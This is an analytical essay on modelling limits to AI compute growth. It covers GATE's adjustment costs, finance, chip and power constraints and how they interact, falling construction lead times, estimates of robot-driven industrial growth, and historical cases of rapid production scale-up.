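*GATE* has no separate limits on chips, grid connections or finance, so its published results show only how much a planner would invest if the cost of faster expansion were the only obstacle to it. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI's launch article for *GATE* gave nearly $20 trillion and called that figure unrealistic. By comparison, Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for actual AI investment in 2026 is $765 billion, or about 0.7 percent of world output.

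The planner chooses to spend this much even though GATE's adjustment costs are very steep. Some of the $25 trillion goes to research, so suppose half goes to hardware. At the default settings, with yearly steps and GATE's starting stock of $10 billion, $12.5 trillion buys hardware with a base price of only $45 billion. The hardware costs 278 times its base price on average, and the last unit costs 1,000 times its base price.

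A planner would accept that because full automation is so valuable. Potlogea and Ho put the world's labour compensation at around $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months is worth $25 trillion before discounting. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how much computing full automation takes, so it doesn't risk wasting the money, and it can use any share of world output without having to persuade a lender.

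Nobody seems to have published a comparison of GATE runs at different values of χ and a, although *GATE* suggests that users try severe adjustment costs, and Epoch AI's online version lets them do so. The investment rule gives a partial answer. The next table shows the gross expansion rate at a q of 4, already high for a private investor, and at a q of 1,000, which the calculation above implies for the planner.

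| χ | a (years) | Expansion at q = 4 | Expansion at q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 3,060% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 147% | 2,250% |
| 4 | 2 (default) | 29% | 450% |
| 4 | 4 | 15% | 225% |
| 5 | 2 | 21% | 231% |
| 5 | 4 | 10% | 116% |

At 30 percent depreciation, the private investor's stock grows in the first two rows and shrinks in the other four. The planner's stock nearly doubles in a year even in the last row. A full run would give different numbers, because q falls as the stock grows and a higher cost changes how much the planner spends on research. Still, whether the stock grows at all depends much more on the adjustment cost parameters for the private investor than for the planner.

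Epoch AI built three add-ons to make the results less extreme. The first, an "R&D wedge", makes the planner underestimate the return on research, as firms do when competitors copy their ideas. The second adds uncertainty about how much work AI can automate. In the reported runs, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks, and finds out only by building enough computing power to reach that level. The third prevents workers who lose their jobs to AI from moving to other tasks.

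The wedge alone barely changes initial investment, even at a setting of 10, because it applies to research and doesn't change the return on hardware. A company that sells computing also captures only part of the computing's social value. If it captured a tenth, a q of 1,000 would become 100, and expansion at the default settings would fall from 450 to 182 percent. Adding uncertainty to the wedge cuts initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. With all three add-ons, the model still predicts 12 percent annual growth when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth above 30 percent around full automation.

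Potlogea and Ho take this as evidence that the acceleration is robust to bottlenecks. It is robust to these three, but none of them limits how many chips the world can make or power. The GATE paper's conclusion lists electricity and chipmaking capacity as constraints that its adjustment costs may not fully capture. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, who discuss the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the odds of its default forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Their objections concern frictions in the rest of the economy, such as in housing and clinical trials, so a better model of compute investment would answer only part of their criticism.

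Real investors differ from the planner in several ways besides the share of the benefits they capture. Potlogea and Ho mention possible regulation, punitive taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of robots, but say they can't identify the main reason for the gap. Risk seems to have too small an effect to explain the gap for hardware. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the AI transition raises the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point and the premium investors demand on shares by about 3 points. For a chip that earns a constant $1 a year per dollar of cost, raising the required return from 10 to 13.5 percent lowers q only from 2.5 to 2.3, because the chip wears out or becomes obsolete quickly.

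Potlogea and Ho also see the $25 trillion as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. A hard limit on hardware production weakens that inference. If the world's plants could make 18 gigawatts of hardware this year, a planner could usefully spend about $810 billion installing it, at $45 billion per gigawatt. Further money could go to new plants and research, but it couldn't buy more hardware this year, however valuable the hardware was.

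### How the limits affect one another

So far the example has treated the three limits as independent, but a chip shortage also uses up money by raising prices. Suppose buyers spend everything they can raise. In year one they have $900 billion for 18 gigawatts, so a gigawatt costs $50 billion instead of $45 billion. By year three they have $2,025 billion for 30.4 gigawatts, and a gigawatt costs $67 billion. If chipmakers collect the whole increase, hardware in year three costs 80 percent more than its base price.

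A modeller should test whether finance binds by its effect on the quantity of hardware, not by whether firms have spent their whole budget. Firms can run out of money even when the supply of chips is the binding limit. In that case, another $100 billion would only raise the price of chips, while another gigawatt of chips would add a gigawatt of hardware and lower the price. The same effect can appear in a model of the whole economy. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, household saving has to finance the full value of the capital stock, so the same saving supports less capital when the price of capital rises.

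Spare finance can still be useful if buyers commit it early. Suppose buyers in the example use it to pay deposits on new chip plants and power equipment, and that from year three this raises annual growth in chip supply from 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold and in power from 1.2-fold to 1.3-fold. The five-year total then rises from 155 to 177 gigawatts. The basic test gave finance a value of zero because it did not let money change the other two limits. A modeller who includes deposits should rerun the finance test.

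The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that temporary shortages may encourage over-investment, because firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity and must honour them even if demand disappoints. Paying a deposit to get a plant built therefore leaves the buyer more exposed to a slump.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models why firms might spend too much. Firms compete for a few dominant positions and commit capital early, partly with debt, to get a head start. If revenue disappoints, they have to sell specialised hardware cheaply, and the losses grow with their debt. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level, or around three times that level where demand is less elastic. In the related scenarios in the annual report, capital spending and debt payments both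 reduce the sector's surplus, which could turn negative if AI disappoints. These results concern how much firms spend, not how quickly suppliers can deliver, so the race belongs in a model's finance limit, with separate limits for chips and power.

Suppose the race raised finance in the example by half in every year. Without it, the five-year total would fall only from 155 to 147 gigawatts, because limits on chips and power kept most of the extra money from adding capacity. If the race had tripled finance, removing it would cut the total to 88 gigawatts. When physical limits are tight, moderate over-investment therefore mostly raises prices, though some of the money may also pay for new plants.

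A compute model needs only a simple spending cap equal to this year's cash flow plus new borrowing. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, predicts that firms will rely less on cash flow and more on debt, with private lenders playing a rapidly growing role. If $600 billion of the $900 billion cap came from cash flow and the rest from lenders, a sudden stop in lending would cut the finance limit from 20 gigawatts to 13, well below chip supply. Because a limit with a shadow price of zero can start to bind within months, the modeller should also test what happens when each limit tightens.

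Long waits can cause lenders to pull back. Lee and Greenbaum expect bottlenecks mainly to delay construction, without reducing how much companies eventually build. But if enough projects stall at once, investors may doubt that the revenue will arrive in time, and postpone or shrink their plans. They think the situation in April 2026 was closer to delay alone than to a cut in investment, though not by much.

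A model can include this reaction with one rule. Suppose lenders and investors cut finance by a quarter after any year when firms turn less than 80 percent of the available money into working capacity, and otherwise increase it by half. In year two of the example, finance would pay for 30 gigawatts, but chip supply allows only 23.4, or 78 percent. Finance therefore falls to enough for 22.5 gigawatts in year three and becomes the binding limit for two years. This lowers the total from 155 gigawatts to 143.

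Removing the finance limit in this version adds 12 gigawatts, which makes finance look like an independent problem. Removing the chip limit adds 14, partly because money no longer goes unused in year two and lenders stay confident for longer. When limits affect one another, the modeller has to loosen each one from the start of the run. Loosening chip supply only in year three, when finance already binds, would add nothing that year and hide the cause of the shortage.

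## Deciding whether the limits loosen as AI automates production

If robots take over the work of building chip plants and power stations, the limits on chips and power could loosen. A model that keeps those limits fixed may then underestimate long-run growth, though it is probably about right for the first few years after automation. Two recent estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated economy at roughly a year. Both partly account for construction time, but neither includes a formula for the extra cost of building quickly.

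### What fixed limits do in the long run

*GATE* keeps its two adjustment cost parameters constant throughout a run. Better chips lower the base price of hardware, but a given percentage expansion costs the same multiple of that price in every year, even after production is fully automated. Users can choose a milder cost function to represent a breakthrough in chipmaking, but that function applies from the first year.

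Halving the timescale *a* doubles the expansion rate at any given q. With a q of 4 and GATE's other parameters at their defaults, cutting *a* from 2 years to 1 raises the expansion rate from 29 percent a year, slightly too low to cover replacement, to 59 percent.

A fixed ceiling on the growth of chip output matters more. If chip plants can raise output by only 25 percent a year, the compute stock eventually grows at 25 percent a year too, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

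A fixed lead time slows growth whenever new machines have to produce the next ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by the researcher Damon Binder, includes a simple case. Each unit of capital produces κ units of new capital a year, which enter use after τ years. The growth rate g then solves

g = κe^(−gτ)

The table gives g, as a continuous yearly rate, for two levels of productivity.

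| κ | No delay | τ = 0.1 years | τ = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

With a one-year lead time, making machines ten times as productive multiplies the growth rate by only 3.3. An error in the assumed lead time can therefore dominate the results of a simulated growth explosion, even if it hardly matters at today's growth rates.

### Letting the parameters change

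A simple rule for a falling lead time is

lead time = F + W × (1 − s + s/k)

F is the time for steps that nobody can speed up, W is the time the remaining work takes today, s is the share of that work that machines do, and k is how many times faster they do it. Suppose F is 6 months, W is 18 months, and k is 3 because machines can work around the clock. The lead time falls from 24 months to 18 when machines do half the work, and to 12 when they do all of it. If machines did half the work infinitely fast, the lead time would still be 15 months, because the fixed steps would take six months and people would need nine for their half.

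The share s has to refer to construction work. GATE's overall automated share is unsuitable because GATE ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and doesn't separate manual work from office work. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip design next and chip production last. A modeller who used the overall share would shorten construction times too early.

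Falling lead times also cause a programming error that is easy to miss. If the lead time drops steadily from 24 months to 12 over two years, suppliers deliver three years' worth of orders in those two years. Code that sets current deliveries equal to the orders placed one lead time ago counts only two years' worth and loses a third of the hardware. Jafari and colleagues' backlog equation avoids the problem, because a modeller can raise the delivery rate μ without losing any orders.

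A ceiling that grows with the stock of machines can take the form

yearly ceiling = X + rM

where X is what human-run plants can make, M is the number of machines and r is how many new machines each one adds in a year. Suppose X is 10 and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If r is zero, the stock levels off at 100 machines. If r is 0.05, it levels off at 200. If r is 0.3, it never levels off, and growth settles at 20 percent a year. The outcome changes completely when r passes the rate of wear, so a modeller should test values on both sides.

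*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes similar regimes for robots. In one, robots sustain their own numbers but the population still levels off. The formula above gives that result if r falls as M grows, for instance because every machine needs a part in limited supply.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how production might speed up in stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching through cameras and advising each one in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs.

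Those factors describe labour and management, but workers also need equipment. A chip plant that already runs day and night would not make twice as many chips with twice the staff. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how far a ceiling on chip supply could rise.

The next stage is factories in which robots build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturing added in 2022 with its $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the sector needs about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Better management by AI might make it two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

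They acknowledge that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that building faster might cost more, but they call this a small factor and don't adjust the number for it. Binder's formula can. Ignoring wear, the manufacturing figures give a doubling time of 1.4 years if new capital starts producing at once and 2.0 years if it starts after a one-year delay. If AI triples productivity, the doubling time is just under six months without the delay and about a year with it.

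The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and specifies that it applies only if factory construction isn't a bottleneck.

Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the five-month doubling time to between one and two years because the price of a robot today covers the use of an existing factory, while rapid growth requires new ones. Doubling in five months would also require building those factories in weeks, at a very large extra cost. They then roughly halve the result because AI would replace paid engineers. They account for construction time and the extra cost of building quickly only by judging that neither matters much once doubling takes two years.

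The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". One to three years seems a fair reading.

They also expect growth to speed up, because robots get cheaper to make with experience. In their central case, the growth rate doubles after about three doublings of the robot stock. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine, and so on. These times add up to six years, so a simulation with this rule would reach an infinite number of robots after six years unless it also included a delay that doesn't shrink.

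### Binder's estimate from US industry data

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that output could double roughly every year if robots and computers replaced all workers but production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017. This is the maximum rate at which the whole system of industries could reproduce itself. Binder calculates it from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, combined with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out.

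The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the assumptions one at a time. These are continuous yearly growth rates.

| Assumption added | Plants used as now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
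| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

A rate of 0.59 means doubling every 1.2 years, and 0.32 means every 2.2 years.

The calculation includes construction time, and the table uses delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder sets the delay at half the construction time because builders use materials gradually, so a six-month delay represents a year-long project. Longer delays slow growth but don't stop it. For plants staffed day and night, before accounting for costlier mining, building delays of one and two years lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60 and 0.49, respectively.

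The model has no adjustment cost, but a modeller can add one. If 8 percent of capital wears out each year, the quadratic cost that GATE uses for ordinary capital, with *a* set to 1 year, would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.58. This would raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.2, or to 1.7 with *a* at 3 years, the top of the range that GATE cites. Growth is still rapid in both cases, though nobody has measured adjustment costs when capital is growing nearly this fast.

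Binder also leaves out queues. The third part of the series includes the three months it takes to make a power transformer but not the years a buyer waits for one. Its automated scenario sets the time for permits to zero. Leaving out the queue makes sense for an economy that has had time to build enough transformer factories, but much less sense for the first few years.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly energy output could double during this transition. Today's economy makes many consumer goods but few of the machines that make other machines, so it must build up those industries first. With plants staffed day and night, energy output takes 2.4 years to double without construction delays and about 4 years with realistic ones. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. These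 figures assume that full automation has already arrived and that a planner directs all investment, so the real transition would probably take longer.

The calculation has a more serious gap for compute. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but added that the question needed more investigation. That small share is weak evidence against a bottleneck. EUV machines are a tiny part of what data centres cost, yet the output of advanced chips can't outgrow the supply of these machines for long. If ASML could expand production of them by only 30 percent a year and nobody found a substitute, growth in anything that needs the most advanced chips would eventually be limited to about that rate. This limit wouldn't apply to robots that can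 run on older chips.

Introducing a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. The tables describe what the machinery could do if its owners reinvested nearly everything, but a forecast also needs to address whether they would.

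### How fast factories have expanded under pressure

Historical evidence supports a more cautious view. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, collects cases in which demand for a complex product jumped.

| Case | Yearly growth in output before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
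| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They conclude that demand shocks raised the yearly growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. For example, growth in US fighter production rose from 25 percent a year to 180 percent. That is about a sevenfold increase in the percentage growth rate, but the multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8, a factor of about 2.2.

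The recent 2.5-fold growth in AI chip sales already reflects the demand shock that began with the release of ChatGPT. Applying the same factors to that growth would give 3.5- to 5.5-fold growth, but it would count the shock twice.

The first delay is the time it takes to build new factories. Denain and Rivière report that the fastest Chinese projects take 6 to 9 months and typical ones take 10 to 12, while projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. US carmakers can refit an existing plant in 6 to 10 months. A Western country that learned to build like China would cut its lead times by half or more, even without robots. In VerWey's data, the regional gap is narrower for chip plants.

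A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that sit between motor and joint. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the factories throughout and mostly set aside robots that build robots, so their estimates apply to the years before automation speeds up robot production.

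### Could everyone build like xAI?

The best-known example of fast AI data centre construction is Colossus, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI. When its 100,000 H100s came online in September 2024, Musk wrote that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI estimates that a project of that size typically takes two years.

xAI saved much of the time by starting with a building. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*, it took over a vacant Electrolux factory, and its power supply often ran ahead of the grid. gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that xAI used gas turbines that initially had no permits, and that a new substation took 97 days instead of the usual two and a half years. Tesla batteries smoothed out the swings in demand, according to R&D World. The 122 days also leave out the time it took to make the chips.

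xAI has repeated the feat. It doubled the number of processors in another 92 days, and by early 2026 it had filled three existing buildings, with a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant to power them, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

It would be much harder for everyone to do this at once. Colossus drew about 250 megawatts after it doubled in size, so the roughly 36 gigawatts that Europe 2031's forecast implies for 2026 would fill 144 such sites. Each would need a large empty building, a substation built quickly and turbines that other buyers wait years for. A utility can move one customer to the front of the queue, but it can't do that for all 144 sites. If chips are the binding limit, building data centres faster would only leave more halls waiting for hardware. Colossus is good evidence that AI hardware can be installed in months, but it provides almost no evidence about how long chip plants take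 to build.

### Steps that resist acceleration

Some steps take a fixed time however many workers or robots are available. The appendix to the third part of Binder's series lists hardening concrete, curing furnace linings, and raising the share of working chips a plant produces. Precast concrete cures for two weeks. An advanced wafer spends about 90 days in production, but only a third of that in Binder's automated scenario.

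Steps that must happen in sequence are slower still. Suppose engineers at a new chip plant need ten rounds of production to find and fix its defects, and each round depends on the results of the last. At 90 days a round, that takes two and a half years, even if AI analyses every wafer instantly. At 30 days a round, it takes ten months. Real plants save some time by overlapping test batches, but adding engineers doesn't make a wafer finish sooner.

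Permits depend on agencies, courts and neighbours. Epoch AI notes that US federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though it expects them to be less of an obstacle now. AI can write a permit application quickly, but governments decide whether to shorten the review.

Single suppliers are another obstacle. Robots elsewhere in the economy can't make ASML's machines or Zeiss's mirrors until those firms share what they know or a rival learns it independently.

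The purely physical obstacles look the weakest. Concrete curing and wafer production take weeks or months, so a model with a minimum lead time of six months would cover most of these delays. The stronger reasons to expect the limits to loosen slowly are permits, suppliers with no competitors, and the years it takes to build the first machines that make other machines.

### When only design gets faster

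AI will probably speed up design well before it speeds up building. Suppose a chip plant needs 12 months of design, 23 months of construction and 12 months to reach full output, or 47 months in all. If AI cut the design time by 90 percent and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 36 months, a reduction of 23 percent. Eliminating design would save only about one more month.

The effect on long-run growth is even smaller, because design ties up few materials and a company that expects growth can start designing early. The delay that slows growth is the time machines and concrete sit unused, which averages about 23.5 months here (half the construction time plus the 12 months before full output). The table uses κ = 1, on the assumption that a working plant could reproduce its own value in a year.

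| Change | Months from first plan to full output | Long-run growth rate | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| Design 90% faster | 36 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| Construction and ramp-up take half the time | 30 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| All three 90% faster | 5 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

Faster design still matters after a surprise because it brings the first new plants to full output 11 months sooner. A modeller can therefore shorten the planning delay as soon as AI takes over office work, and keep the construction and ramp-up times unchanged until the simulation has enough robots to do the building.
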